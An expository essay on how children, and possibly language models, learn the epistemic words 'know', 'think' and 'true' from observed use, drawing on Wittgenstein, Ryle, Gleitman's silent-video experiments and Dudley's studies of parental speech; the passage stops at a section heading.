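# Learning "truth" and "knowledge" from observed use, in children and language models

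## The claim about how epistemic words are learned

People use epistemic words, such as "know", "believe", "certain" and "true", to assess thought or speech in relation to how things are. Few small children hear these words defined, but they do hear them used in conversation. Suppose a three-year-old says that her toy rabbit is under the bed. "Good, you know where it is," says her father, "so go and fetch it." She looks, and the rabbit isn't there. "Oh, you thought you knew where it was," he says. When the rabbit turns up in the laundry basket, he adds, "Now you know where it is."

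Within a few minutes the father has applied "know" to his daughter, taken it back and applied it again. She was equally sure before and after the search, so her confidence cannot explain why he changed his wording. The difference was whether the rabbit was where she thought it was. A child who noticed this would have learned something about "know" that nobody had told her.

Common sense suggests that children learn most words in roughly this way. In *The Structural Sources of Verb Meanings*, the psychologist Gleitman (1990) wrote that this was still the dominant position on vocabulary learning and traced it to John Locke, who wrote in 1690 that people show a child the thing and then repeat its name. She pointed out that some version of it has to be right, because children cannot be born knowing which sound goes with which meaning. Greek and Urdu, for example, do not use the English sound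 "run" for running. But she questioned whether watching is enough to learn verbs, and later experiments in which adults tried to guess verbs from their settings gave her doubt some support for "know" and "think".

### The argument in five steps

An *application* is a use of a word to describe a particular case, as when the father told his daughter that she knew where the rabbit was. An *observed application* is one that a learner witnesses, together with whatever the learner can perceive of its circumstances. A word's *conditions of use* are the circumstances in which applying it is correct. These can differ from the circumstances in which people actually apply it. For example, the father's first "you know" was sincere but wrong. *Mastery* is the ability to apply a word correctly, including to new cases. An *account* is an explicit statement of a word's conditions of use. A *language model*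 is a program that developers train to predict text and then usually adjust using human ratings and rewards for checked results.

The argument runs:

1. Children learn "know" and "true" from observed applications.
2. What they learn in this way is the words' conditions of use.
3. Whoever has learned a word's conditions of use can give a correct account of them.
4. A language model meets the same kind of applications in text.
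5. So a language model, too, could grasp the conditions of use of "know" and "true", and explain them.

Someone can accept part of this and reject the rest. They can agree that children learn "know" by watching others use it, but deny that these observations settle how the word applies to the next case, since any finite set of applications fits more than one rule. The claim that mastering a word brings with it an account of how the word is used looks doubtful on its face. The Oxford philosopher Ryle (1953) remarked that a doctor uses the word "cause" as well as anyone but may be unable to answer a philosopher's questions about how he uses it. The conclusion is only about what a language model *could* do this way, so a current model that confused "know" and "think" would not refute it.

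Learners also face different problems with the two words. "Know" and "think" can both occur in the *sentence frame*, or grammatical pattern, "someone ___ that something is so". Dudley (2017), in *The Role of Input in Discovering Presupposition Triggers*, explains that they differ because "know" is *factive*, meaning that a speaker who uses it takes the truth of the following clause for granted. A speaker who says "John knows that Mary is home" is committed to Mary being home. The same is normally true of "John doesn't know that Mary is home", whereas "John doesn't think that Mary is home" may even suggest that she is out. "True" applies to claims rather than people. Its simplest description is the *equivalence schema*, "the claim that p is true if and only if p", where p can be any statement. For example, the claim that the rabbit is in the basket is true if and only if the rabbit is in the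 basket.

### Augustine's picture and Wittgenstein's objection

Philosophers who discuss learning by watching often start from a passage in Augustine's *Confessions* (c. 400), which Wittgenstein quoted at the start of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). Augustine says that as an infant he saw his elders name an object and move towards it. He gathered which thing they meant from their faces, the direction of their eyes and their tone of voice, and concluded that the sound was its name. He also says that he gradually came to understand words by repeatedly hearing them in their proper places in various sentences.

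Wittgenstein thought this account fit only some words. In the *Brown Book*, he says that a person who describes learning this way has in mind words like "sugar" and "table", and is not primarily thinking of words like "not" or "perhaps". "Know" does not fit easily with "sugar" and "table" either, because the father can point to the rabbit, the basket and his daughter, but not to her knowing something as opposed to being sure of it.

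Wittgenstein also objected that pointing leaves a word's meaning open even when there is something to point at. In the *Blue Book*, he imagined someone explaining the invented word "tove" by pointing to a pencil and saying "this is tove". The learner could take "tove" to mean pencil, round, wood, one or hard. Saying "this *colour*" or "this *number*" helps only a learner who already knows those words. He makes the same point about chess in the *Investigations*. "This is the king" tells a newcomer how to use the piece only if the newcomer already has some idea of what a piece in a game is. In his view, a learner can sensibly ask for a name only if they already know how to do something with it.

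The rabbit exchange has the same gap. It might serve as a *paradigm case*, an example used to teach or explain a word, in which the girl holding the rabbit at the end is an example of a person who knows. But the girl could also conclude that "know" applies to people who have found what they were looking for, or to people whose fathers agree with them. The exchange fits all these guesses. More exchanges would rule some of them out, provided that her initial guesses include the right one.

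Wittgenstein criticized Augustine for treating the child as if she already had a language, only not the local one, or could already think but not yet speak. Current research on word learning often deliberately makes the same assumption, so that the child's guesses about meaning draw on concepts she already has. Gleitman set aside the question of where a child's concepts of running or thinking come from and studied a learner who already has them. Dudley likewise assumes that the child has a stock of concepts and must work out which of them "know" expresses. Infants in their first or second year seem to be sensitive to what other people believe, which gives this assumption some support, although psychologists still dispute what those results show. If the results hold up, Augustine's picture is nearer the truth for "think" than Wittgenstein's criticism would suggest. They help less with "know",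 because a child could keep track of what someone believes without being able to tell whether the belief amounts to knowledge.

Wittgenstein accepted that people can learn by watching, and that someone might pick up simple board games this way, go on to harder ones and never formulate a rule. But he denied that pointing and naming can teach a word without a surrounding activity. In his example, a builder calls out "slab" and an assistant has learned to bring one. With different training, he says, the same pointing would have produced quite a different understanding. He called the whole of such an activity, words and actions together, a "language-game". On this view, the girl can learn from her father's correction because she already looks for things, tells others where they are and goes to fetch them. The first step of the argument still holds, provided that the learner who gets "know" from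 observed applications also takes part in what she observes.

### Three things that "use" can mean

Wittgenstein also suggested that for a large class of cases, though not for all, the meaning of a word is its use in the language. This makes the second step of the argument attractive, because if the meaning of "know" is its use, children who observe its use seem to observe its meaning. But "use" can mean what people say, what it is correct to say, or the practice in which saying it has a point.

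Dudley reports that in one collection of conversations between parents and children, "know" occurred 1,608 times, "think" 1,300 times and "apple" 37 times. Yet over 90 per cent of children understand "apple" by 18 months, while they master "know" at about three at the earliest, and some have still not mastered it at four and a half. Dudley calls the comparison rough, but it shows that how often children hear a word does not by itself determine when they learn it. Such counts record what people say, which Ryle called *usage*, a custom or fashion. He noted that there is no such thing as a misusage, any more than there is a "miscustom".

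A word can be misused, so there is a standard for using it correctly. Ryle compared words with coins. A child in the village shop learns the technique of paying and taking change partly by noticing what others do, without surveying how people use money. Hearing how many people in other places handle money well or badly does not improve her grasp of it. The American philosopher Stanley Cavell made a similar point in the 1950s, when a critic asked how anyone could verify statements about what "we" say. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ordinary Language Philosophy*, he replied that such statements are about what people can or ought to say, given what the expression means, and do not in general report what people do say.

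"Correct" is also ambiguous between using words as competent speakers do and saying something true. In an example from Norman Malcolm, a follower of Wittgenstein, someone says he knows for certain, from the smell, that carrots are cooking on the stove, but you have just lifted the lid and seen turnips. His English was correct, but what he said was false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that critics of Malcolm's school often confused these two standards. Conditions of use, as defined above, include what is in the pot, so the man applied "know" to himself where it did not apply. A bystander who heard him but never saw under the lid could not have told this faulty application from a sound one.

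Wittgenstein asked how someone watching a game with no written rules could distinguish a player's mistake from correct play. He answered that players' behaviour contains characteristic signs of a mistake, and that one could recognise a person correcting a slip of the tongue without knowing the language. A learner could use such signs to tell correct uses of epistemic words from mistaken ones. "You thought you knew where it was" is one example. It also puts two epistemic terms side by side, and *The Development of the Meanings of Think and Know Through Conversation* (Kessler Shaw, 1999) lists mothers' contrasts between related mental verbs among the features of conversation that may help two-year-olds with their first sentences using such verbs. What people say therefore contains evidence about what it is correct to say, but the evidence is patchy because people correct only the errors they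 catch. The father would not have corrected his first "you know" if he had never sent his daughter to look.

The remaining sense of "use" concerns what people are doing when they apply the word. People say "she knows where it is" to tell someone whom to ask, and "now you know" to end a search. A person might be able to sort every case correctly into knowing and not knowing without understanding why anyone sorts them. Wittgenstein's talk of language-games suggests that this person has missed part of the word's use. Ryle, by contrast, warned against confusing the use of an expression with its usefulness: a traveller abroad asks how many pesetas a thing costs, and has no need to ask what a peseta is for. That is fair for pesetas, whose purpose every traveller already understands, but it is less clear that a newcomer to "know" already understands the word's purpose.

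### How a language model is trained

Developers take a very large body of text, such as web pages, books and computer code, often with images added, and split the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training then computes a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that did come next. Using natural logarithms, the penalty is about 1.61 for a probability of 0.2 and about 0.11 for a probability of 0.9. An algorithm shifts all the adjustable numbers slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. No one has to tell the model what "know" means. But suppose a woman in a story insists that she knows where the key is, opens the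 drawer and finds it empty, and the next sentence begins "She had only". A model that gives "thought" a high probability there will receive a smaller penalty than one that does not.

The resulting model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers therefore train it further on sample conversations with the kind of replies they want. People compare or rate different replies to the same request, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and developers use the predicted ratings as rewards to make highly rated kinds of reply more likely. Developers also reward results that a computer can check, such as the answer to a mathematical problem or code that passes its tests. This later training can change how a model uses epistemic words, because raters may favour a confident "yes" or a cautious "I'm not certain" for reasons of their own.

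A language model learns the circumstances in which a word is applied mostly through more words, so where the girl saw a laundry basket, the model gets the phrase "laundry basket". Its training text also contains accounts of what words mean, including dictionary entries, textbooks and many philosophy articles on what knowledge is, which three-year-olds have not read. A model that explains "know" correctly may be drawing on those accounts. If so, its success is not evidence that a learner can work out an account from applications alone.

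### Understanding "know" and knowing things

Understanding the word "know" is separate from knowing things. Malcolm's man in the kitchen understood "know for certain" but did not know what was in the pot. A one-year-old may know where her rabbit is without having a word for knowing. Similarly, a person can say many true things before being able to call any of them "true".

With language models the two questions are easy to confuse, because the most common tests count right answers to factual questions. A high score shows that a model's answers are accurate in the field tested, but not whether the model would stop saying that the girl "knew" once the space under the bed turned out to be empty, or whether it would say that she knew if she had named the laundry basket as a pure guess. A model that often gets geography wrong might handle both cases correctly.

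## Whether "know" and "think" can be learned by watching

In the simplest version of the argument's first step, a child pairs each word with what she can see when people say it. She hears "cat" when cats are around and "throw" when someone throws something, and over many occasions she keeps the meaning that fits them all. Gillette, Gleitman and colleagues (1998) tested this procedure on university students in *Human Simulations of Vocabulary Learning*. Students already have the concepts of knowing and thinking, and the English words for them. If they cannot recognise "know" from the scenes in which mothers say it, the reason cannot be that they lack the concept.

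### Guessing words from silent videos

The researchers filmed four mothers at home, each playing for about an hour with a child of 18 to 24 months, and chose the 24 nouns and 24 verbs that the mothers used most. For each word, they chose six clips of a mother saying it, muted them and added a beep where she said the word. A clip usually ran from 30 seconds before the beep to 10 seconds after it. The 84 students each worked through eight nouns and eight verbs. They knew which words were nouns and which were verbs, and they wrote down a guess after every beep. After the sixth, they made a final guess that could draw on all six clips.

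The final guesses were right for 45 per cent of the nouns and 15 per cent of the verbs. For each word, 28 adult students watched the clips. Every noun was identified by at least one student, but nobody identified "think", "like", "love", "say", "have", "make" or "pop", and nobody identified "know" after watching mothers say it six times.

The marking was so strict that "understand" would have counted as a wrong answer for "know", so the researchers asked three raters to mark more generously, accepting "puppet" for "elephant" and "grab" for "give". This raised the scores only to 52.5 per cent for nouns and 25.9 per cent for verbs.

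In a second experiment, 60 other students rated how readily each of the 48 words called up a mental image. Nearly all the nouns scored higher than nearly all the verbs. Once the researchers accounted for these ratings, whether a word was a noun or a verb made no detectable difference to how easily it was guessed. They supposed that "thought" and "knowledge" would be as hard to guess as "think" and "know" if mothers said them as often. They admitted that their conclusion is close to a tautology, since it amounts to saying that people can learn by observation alone only the words for what they can observe.

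Seeing more occasions helped, but not much with verbs. The most popular guess was right for 9 of the 24 nouns after the first beep and 15 at the end. For verbs, it was right for 4 of the 24 at first and 6 at the end. The wrong guesses for verbs were often vague. "Look" made up 14.8 per cent of the wrong final guesses and "play" another 11.5 per cent, and "look" became more popular as the beeps went on.

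This happens because a learner who remembers every scene and looks for what they have in common will drop any specific guess that a scene contradicts. If the child is stacking blocks in one clip and reaching for a cup in the next, the learner drops both "stack" and "reach". "Look" fits almost any scene of a mother playing with a child, so later scenes are unlikely to rule it out.

Children may avoid this problem. The researchers pointed out that seeing six scenes in a row made the earlier ones unusually easy to remember, and that a learner who kept only her latest guess would be less likely to choose general words. Medina, Snedeker and colleagues (2011), in *How Words Can and Cannot Be Learned by Observation*, later found that learners do keep a single guess until something contradicts it, and forget the alternatives and the details of earlier scenes. This may keep them from settling on vague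 words, but it does not make "know" much easier to learn, because a learner still has to guess "know" at some point and the scenes give her little reason to.

Gillette and colleagues warned against reading their percentages as estimates of how well children do. The camera missed part of each scene, some of the occasions may have been unusually unhelpful, and a child might hear a word 800 times before she learns it. On one of the three word lists, participants identified nouns only slightly more often than verbs, partly because most of the clips for "hat" showed a child using a visor to carry a basketball. The researchers emphasized the overall gap between nouns and verbs because young children's vocabularies show the same gap.

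Two further differences matter for "know" in particular. The students were watching other people's conversations, whereas a child's parent is often using the word about her. The girl whose father says "you know where it is" can tell how sure she feels, and then finds out whether the rabbit is there. The mothers were also talking to children under two, a year or more before most children master "know". Conversations with a three-year-old, such as one about where she thought her rabbit was, probably offer more clues to the word's meaning. So the experiment is good evidence that an onlooker cannot identify "know" from what is visible when people say it, but weaker evidence that a child who takes part in the conversation cannot.

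### What the rest of the sentence adds

Outside the laboratory, children hear "know" in sentences. Another experiment in the same report used play sessions between eight mothers and their children, aged about 21 months, and again used the 24 most frequent verbs. The researchers divided 120 students into six groups and gave each group different clues to the same 349 occasions.

| What the students had to go on | Verbs identified |
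|---|---|
| Short silent video clips | 7.7% |
| The nouns from each sentence, in alphabetical order | 16.5% |
| The clips and the nouns | 29% |
| The sentences, with nonsense for every noun and verb | 51.7% |
| The sentences, with nonsense for the verbs only | 75% |
| The sentences, with nonsense for the mystery verb only, and the clips | 90.4% |

Two of the increases were not statistically significant: the one from clips to nouns, and the last one, where scores were already near the top.

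In the sentences without real nouns or verbs, the researchers kept the word order, the grammatical endings and small words such as "the" and "that". "I think the doggie wants it" would have become something like "I GORP the blick zeps it". Students identified 90 per cent of the mental verbs ("see", "look", "want", "know", "like" and "think") from these sentences, but only 40 per cent of the others. Nobody had identified "know" or "think" from the silent clips, so the verbs that were hardest to identify from the scene were the easiest to identify from the grammar.

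A sentence frame can narrow a verb's meaning. A child who hears "Grandma gorps" might guess that "gorp" means "sneeze" or "sleep", which need only one participant. "Grandma gorps the ball" adds a second participant, so "kick" becomes a better guess than "sneeze". "Grandma gorps the ball to Daddy" suggests that something passes from one person to another. In each case, the number of phrases around the verb reflects the number of participants in what it describes.

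Suppose a child hears the made-up verb "gorp" in "Grandma gorps that the ball is under the bed". A whole statement follows the verb, which fits meanings like "believe", "know", "hope" and "say" but not "kick" or "sneeze". The child has narrowed thousands of possible meanings to a small family without seeing anything happen. If people also say "Grandma gorps where the ball is", she can rule out "think" and "hope", because English speakers don't say "Grandma thinks where the ball is". "Know", "say" and "remember" are still possible. If Grandma hasn't spoken, "say" is less likely.

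Psychologists call this way of learning *syntactic bootstrapping*. Its defenders accept that grammar supplies only part of a verb's meaning. As Gillette and colleagues noted, "freeze" and "burn" occur in the same grammatical frames, and there is no "hot syntax" or "cold syntax". To tell the two verbs apart, a learner also needs to see what is happening when they are used.

The students' success with frames also needs some discounting, because they were identifying words they had used for most of their lives. Someone who sees "I don't GORP" may recognise the familiar phrase "I don't know" without working anything out. A child can also pick up such phrases with little grasp of the verb inside them. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* describes young children using "I do not know" to escape from questions and "I think" to mean "maybe". Snedeker (2000)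 distinguished three questions about learning a word from the scenes that accompany it: how much evidence about its meaning the scenes contain, whether children can extract that evidence, and whether they actually use it. Studies of adults address only the first question, whether the evidence comes from scenes or from sentences.

In *When we think about thinking*, Papafragou, Cassidy and Gleitman (2006) went further by testing children as well as adults and using scenes that make a belief conspicuous. In one filmed story, a boy brings food to his grandmother, but the figure in the bed is a cat in disguise. In another version, the grandmother is really there. A character then describes what happened using an invented verb, either with an object, as in "he gorps a basket of food", or with a "that" clause about the grandmother. Both children and adults were more likely to guess that the verb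 was about thinking when the boy was mistaken. A "that" clause was a more reliable clue than even the most helpful scene, and the two together worked far better than either alone.

The girl looking under the bed for her rabbit is in this kind of situation. She acts on a belief that is plainly wrong, and her father says "you thought you knew" at that moment. Knowledge is harder to notice, because a person who knows where something is simply goes and gets it. Scenes like the girl's may therefore help a learner more with "think" than with "know".

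A more recent school study seems to be a counterexample. *The Role of the Visual Versus Verbal Modality in Learning Novel Verbs* found that pupils learned new action verbs better from verbal presentation than from visual presentation, but found no such advantage for mental verbs. Its researchers called this surprising and suggested that the sentence frames might be responsible. The mental verbs had meanings such as thinking about sweets or dreaming about a book, and no clause followed them. If the frames are responsible, a child learning "think" or "know" needs to hear it with a clause, and more talk of other kinds may not help. The study did not compare sentences with and without a clause, so this explanation is a guess.

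### How a blind child understood "look" and "see"

Children who are blind from birth learn "look" and "see" without any visible scene. Gleitman's 1990 article drew on a study of such children that she and the psychologist Barbara Landau published in 1985 as *Language and Experience*. Sighted three-year-olds who were blindfolded and told to "look up" turned their covered faces towards the ceiling. A blind girl of about the same age kept her head still and raised her hands.

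She took "look" to mean "examine", which she did by touch, rather than simply "touch". When an experimenter told her to touch an object but not look at it, she tapped or stroked it. When the experimenter said she could now look at it, she explored it all over with her hands.

Her mother often said "look" when something was within the girl's reach, but she also said "hold" and "give" then, so the girl would not have learned from the situation alone that "look" was a verb of perceiving. Gleitman argued that she could learn this from the sentences the verbs appeared in. People say "look at this" and "see if it's there", but not "hold if it's there". The girl's own experience would then explain why she connected these verbs with her hands. She still had touch, sound and a mother who talked to her about what she was doing, so her case shows that a learner can manage without seeing the situation,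 but whether text can replace all of it is a harder question.

### Models trained on speech to children

A parent about to make a phone call may say "Let's see if Granny's home!" when nobody is looking at anything. Zhu, McCoy and Frank (2026), in *The Structural Sources of Verb Meanings Revisited*, use this example to show how poorly a verb can match the scene in which a child hears it. They also tested how much the wording of such speech helps a learner that has nothing else to learn from. They trained small language models from scratch on about ten million tokens of speech to English-speaking children. Some models received the sentences unaltered. Others received them with the words in random order, which destroys the grammatical structure around each verb but keeps the same words in the sentence. The rest received sentences with the order intact but with the words around the verb replaced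 by random words of the same grammatical type, so that "eat" no longer occurred especially often with "supper".

The researchers then tested all the models on ordinary sentences of more than ten words. One type of model had to fill in a missing verb. The other, which predicts each word from those before it, had to give the original sentence a higher probability than a copy with a different but similarly common verb. Scrambling the word order impaired both types' handling of verbs more than replacing the neighbouring words did. In the type that predicts the next word, scrambling lowered accuracy by about nine percentage points for mental verbs and about six for physical verbs. In the type that fills gaps, scrambling also affected mental verbs more, but the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.052).

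Zhu and colleagues also tested nouns, to check whether the result was specific to verbs or whether scrambling simply destroys more information of every kind. In the models that predict the next word, replacing the neighbours hurt performance on nouns more than scrambling did, so nouns and verbs seem to depend on different clues. However, the models trained on scrambled sentences were not given normal word order until the test, which may have caused some of their errors.

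The tests also measure whether a model can tell which verb belongs in a sentence. Zhu and colleagues treat this as an indirect measure of whether the model knows what the verb means. It is a reasonable measure for telling "know" from "push", but a less reliable one for knowing when a word applies. "She knew that it was under the bed" is grammatical whether or not the thing was there, so a model could put "know" in the right places in sentences and still apply it to people who are mistaken. The experiment does support the claim that ordinary speech to children contains usable grammatical clues to mental verbs, and that a learner can pick them up without built-in knowledge of grammar. Zhu and colleagues say that their models do not directly simulate a child.

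### Missing concepts or missing information

Many psychologists have instead argued that "know" and "think" come late because a child who has no concept of belief cannot learn a word for it, however often she hears the word and however helpful the sentence. *Hard Words* (Gleitman, Cassidy and colleagues, 2005) argues against this view and cites a 1997 version of it by Alison Gopnik and Andrew Meltzoff. Gopnik and Meltzoff said that "know" and "think" emerge during a child's fourth year, after "see", and that changes in how children use these words parallel changes in how they predict and explain what people do.

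That parallel is the best argument that children lack the concepts. If they lacked only clues to what the words mean, there would be no obvious reason for their predictions about other people to change at the same time. But learning to talk about what people think may help children reason about it, which would also explain the parallel.

Gleitman and colleagues hold that children's main obstacle is a lack of information. The silent videos partly support this view, because students who had all the concepts still learned like babies when they could see only the scene. A lack of information is therefore enough to produce the pattern, but the videos do not show that it does so in children. Gillette and colleagues accepted that conceptual development might also play a part.

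Papafragou's experiment with invented verbs comes closer to testing children directly. A child with no idea of belief could not guess that "gorp" means "think" from any sentence, so the children who guessed it must have had some idea of belief. But most of these children were about four, and someone who thinks younger children lack the concept could agree that four-year-olds have it. The result is evidence against the idea that four-year-olds struggle with such verbs because they cannot conceive of belief, but it doesn't show whether two-year-olds can.

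"Want" is a sharper test, because wanting is as invisible as thinking. Harrigan, Hacquard and Lidz (2018), in *Three-Year-Olds' Understanding of Desire Reports Is Robust to Conflict*, found that three-year-olds understand "want" as adults do, even when the sentence reports a desire that conflicts with their own. Children of the same age are known to have trouble with "think" when the belief is false. So invisibility cannot fully explain why children learn "think" late. A general inability to see that other people's minds differ from one's own cannot fully explain it either, because a child with that problem would also misunderstand "want".

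Each side can adjust its account to fit the result, which narrows the dispute but doesn't settle it. Those who think children lack the concepts can say that children understand desire before belief. Those who think children lack the information to learn the words can point out that "want" and "think" occur in different sentence structures. English speakers say "she wants to go" but "she thinks that it's time to go".

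Some of the difficulty may lie in the sentences themselves. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* recounts an experiment in which children heard that a woman said she had found her slipper when it was really a mouse. When asked what the woman *said* she found, three-year-olds consistently answered "mouse". The sentence had just given them the correct answer, so they did not have to work out what she believed. Their trouble with "think" therefore cannot be due only to a missing concept of belief. They also seem to have trouble with a true sentence that contains a false one. This favours an explanation based on language, though a different one from the shortage of clues in the scene.

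The two words may also need different explanations. Van Elswyk's *Veridicality and the acquisition of think* proposes that children at first use "think" as if whatever a person thinks were true. The proposal rests partly on evidence that children can represent what someone knows more easily than what someone merely believes. If that evidence is right, a missing concept is a more plausible obstacle to learning "think" than to learning "know".

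The findings give good reason to accept that scenes alone do not give children enough information to learn "know" and "think". They do not rule out that children's concept of belief is also delayed, especially before the age of four.

### What remains of the first step

A child who observes someone using a word hears the whole sentence as well as seeing the scene, so it is plausible that children learn "know" and "think" from observed applications. If they had only the word and the visible scene, this claim would probably be false for "know". The experiments do not bear directly on "true", since they tested nouns and verbs.

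A child can use the frame "someone ___ that something is so" only if she can already find the nouns in a sentence and tell how its parts fit together. *Easy Words* (Gleitman and Trueswell, 2018) therefore divides early word learning into two stages. Children first match words to the world, much as Locke described, and so learn words for things they can see. They then use those words to work out the grammar of their language, and use the grammar to learn verbs they could never learn by watching. The father's three-year-old can learn from "you know where it is" because of the other words she has already learned, whereas a one-year-old could hear it all day without learning "know".

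The child learns from the sentence frame that "know", like "think", relates a person to something that could be stated. She may also notice that people say "know where it is" but never "think where it is". Neither fact would stop her from saying that someone "knows" something when that person is sure but wrong.

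## How children come to use "know" and "true" as adults do

Sentence frames do not show a child why her father can say that she "thought" the rabbit was under the bed when it wasn't, but not that she "knew" it was. Dudley divides this into two lessons, and a child could learn the first without the second. The first is that people can know only what is true. The second is that "know" is factive, which means that speakers normally take the truth of what follows it for granted, even when they say that someone doesn't know it.

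### What parents' speech could teach

The most direct way to learn the first lesson is to compare what people are said to know or think with the facts. A child who did this for long enough would notice that what people "know" is always true, while what they "think" is sometimes false. A correction such as "you thought you knew where it was" makes the difference obvious. To find out how often children get such evidence, Dudley analysed conversations from the late 1970s between 24 Boston-area children, aged two to five, and their families. The children heard 1,231 uses of "know" and 1,156 of "think".

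Corrections were rare. Only 8 per cent of the uses of "think" were in the past tense, and fewer than 10 per cent were about anyone outside the conversation. Parents mostly used the verb to say what they themselves thought at that moment, as when a father said at dinner, "I think it's pretty warm now." Dudley estimates that about three-quarters of the uses gave a child little or no chance to observe a false belief. A child who heard nothing else might conclude that whatever people think is true. A single clear correction could prevent this mistake if the child trusted the person who made it, but not every child would hear one.

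The second lesson is even harder to learn by direct comparison, because the child would have to keep track of what speakers already take for granted. Parents seldom said that someone "knows that" something is so, using "know" this way only 131 times, compared with 796 for "think". The claim that followed "know" was already established in the conversation in 15 per cent of cases, compared with 14 per cent in a similar-sized sample for "think". Even adults coding the transcripts found this hard to judge. Their agreement score was only 0.44, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.

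People also use "know" to give news. A father who asks his daughter "Did you know that Grandma is coming?" may be telling her about the visit. An adult would infer that Grandma is coming, but only because adults already understand "know". A child who doesn't understand the word can learn about it from this remark only if she finds out about the visit in some other way, perhaps when Grandma arrives. She could then notice that what people "know" turns out to be true. But she would learn little about how speakers use "know" for things they already take for granted, since her father was announcing the visit.

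Dudley therefore puts more weight on indirect evidence, especially the questions in which children hear "know".

| In the Boston recordings | "Know" | "Think" |
|---|---|---|
| Uses in the past tense | 4% | 8% |
| Uses followed by a question, as in "know where it is" | 52% | None |
| Uses in a yes-or-no question, as in "do you know...?" | 49% | 20% |
| Sampled statements after the verb that the conversation had already established | 15% | 14% |

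A parent who asks "Do you know where the rabbit is?" usually wants the right answer, not just a confident one. A child who understands this could work out that "know" relates a person to the true answer to a question, whereas "think" is used to offer an answer, as in "I think it's in the basket." About 30 per cent of the uses of "know" were in questions of this kind, and in about 41 per cent of the uses of "think" the speaker was presenting something as true.

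Parents ask children "Do you know...?" questions even when they know the answer themselves. During a game of shop, a mother asked her four-year-old, "Do you know what this is?" The girl said "Powder", and her mother confirmed that it was soap powder. Exchanges like this link "know" to checking whether an answer is right.

A verb's use with these questions may also be a clue that it requires truth. Dudley cites Paul Egré's proposal that verbs requiring truth can take either a statement or a question because the two are nearly equivalent. If it is raining, someone who knows whether it is raining knows that it is. But "tell", "decide" and "be certain" can also take questions, and none of them requires truth. Someone can be certain where the rabbit is and be wrong. The child also has to apply what she learns from "know where" to "know that", which she can do only if she treats them as the same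 verb or as closely related ones.

What people use these verbs to do can also mislead a child. "I think it's time for bed" is often an order, so a child who attended only to its purpose might conclude that "think" expresses a desire, as "want" does. She could correct this mistake by noticing that the two verbs occur in different sentence structures. Dudley suggests that children use both purpose and grammar, and that each limits the mistakes they would make by relying on the other alone.

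The difference between the verbs was less obvious in recordings that Dudley later collected from families in Maryland, in which 70 per cent of the uses of "know" and 74 per cent of those of "think" were in statements rather than questions. She points out that many of the statements with "know" were "I don't know", which people say in answer to a question. If she is right, "know" was still used to ask and answer questions, but a child could tell this only by understanding what the speakers were doing.

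### Choosing between two boxes

Researchers have often tested children's grasp of "know" by hiding a toy. In an experiment by Moore, Bryant and Furrow (1989), which Dudley describes, one puppet said something like "I know it's in the red box" and another "I think it's in the blue box". Three-year-olds did not reliably follow the puppet that said "know", but children aged four and over did.

Dudley objects that this tests whether children understand certainty, not truth. Hearing "I'm certain" would help a child find the toy as much as hearing "I know", yet people can be certain of things that are false. A child who took "know" to mean "be very sure" would therefore pass. The test is also hard for a child who does understand "know", and she might fail it, because she also has to work out that the other puppet said "think" because it couldn't make a stronger claim.

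Howard and colleagues (2008) later gave three-year-olds a similar task and found some support for the idea that questions help. Children did better if they heard "know" more often in questions, and worse if they heard it more often with "I" or "we" as its subject.

Younger children may notice a difference between the verbs before they can act on it. *Two- to three-year-old toddlers differentiate the epistemic verbs 'know' and 'think'* reports an eye-tracking experiment at the University of Göttingen with 199 children aged 27 months and 131 aged 36 months. The children saw two characters indicate different boxes as the location of an object. A narrator said that one character knew it was there and the other only thought so, and then asked the children where it was. Before the question, children of both ages tended to look more at the box indicated by the character who knew. After the question,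 they tended to look more at the other box, though this effect was smaller.

The researchers conclude that toddlers distinguish degrees of certainty. Where the toddlers looked before the question fits that conclusion, but their later switch fits it less well, because a child who trusted the character who "knew" should have looked at that character's box when asked for the answer. The pattern is better evidence that toddlers notice a difference between the verbs than that they understand it. Like the puppet experiment, this one doesn't test whether they think that what someone knows must be true.

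Dudley's own experiments come closer to testing this. In the first, which Dudley, Orita and colleagues published as *Three-Year-Olds' Understanding of Know and Think*, children had to find a toy hidden in either a red box or a blue box. A shy puppet called Lambchop whispered to the experimenter, who then gave the child a clue. The most revealing clue was "Lambchop doesn't know that it's in the red box". A child who understands that the speaker takes the toy's location for granted should choose the red box. After "Lambchop doesn't think that it's in the red box", she should choose the blue one.

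Nine adults chose the named box 74 per cent of the time after "doesn't know" and 4 per cent of the time after "doesn't think". The 28 three-year-olds also avoided the named box after "doesn't think", but after "doesn't know" they chose it only about 40 per cent of the time. About 43 per cent of the children consistently answered as if the speaker took the location for granted, while the rest treated "know" like "think".

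Some of the children may have thought the experimenter was only repeating what the puppet had whispered. If Lambchop had whispered "I don't know that it's in the red box", the toy could have been anywhere. In the second experiment, Dudley replaced the puppet with an adult called Chris, who went into a cupboard while the other experimenter whispered the clue. Seven adults now chose the named box every time after "doesn't know". Twenty-eight children aged between three and four and a half chose it 52 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent after "doesn't think". In a third experiment with 41 children, the figures were 48 and 26 per cent.

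The children again varied widely, and age explained little of the variation. Some showed the adult pattern soon after their third birthday, while some four-year-olds did not. Those who failed may still have understood that people can know only what is true, since the test depends on the second lesson. They may also have lost track of the reasoning. The child has to notice that the experimenter takes the location for granted, remember that the experimenter hid the toy and so ought to be right, and act on that conclusion.

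Adults themselves differ in what they infer from "know" and "think". Khemlani (2021), in *Epistemic verbs produce spatial models*, gave 52 adults sentences about what one person knew or thought about another person's mind. When Jesse knew that Winter knew that an animal was a toad, 96 per cent agreed that it was a toad. When Jesse only thought that Winter thought so, 35 per cent agreed. When Jesse thought that Winter knew it, 71 per cent agreed, although Jesse could have been wrong about Winter. Adults, too, often treat what someone thinks as a fact when nothing suggests otherwise.

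Dudley also tried to connect children's answers with what they heard at home by comparing 13 of the most successful children in her third experiment with 12 of the least successful. The less successful group had heard "think" applied to apparently false beliefs more often, the opposite of what one would expect if children learned the difference from such cases. But none of the differences between the groups was statistically reliable, and she had analysed less than 5 per cent of the recordings. Her counts of the clues available to children do not show which ones they use.

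### Why conversation and experiments give different ages

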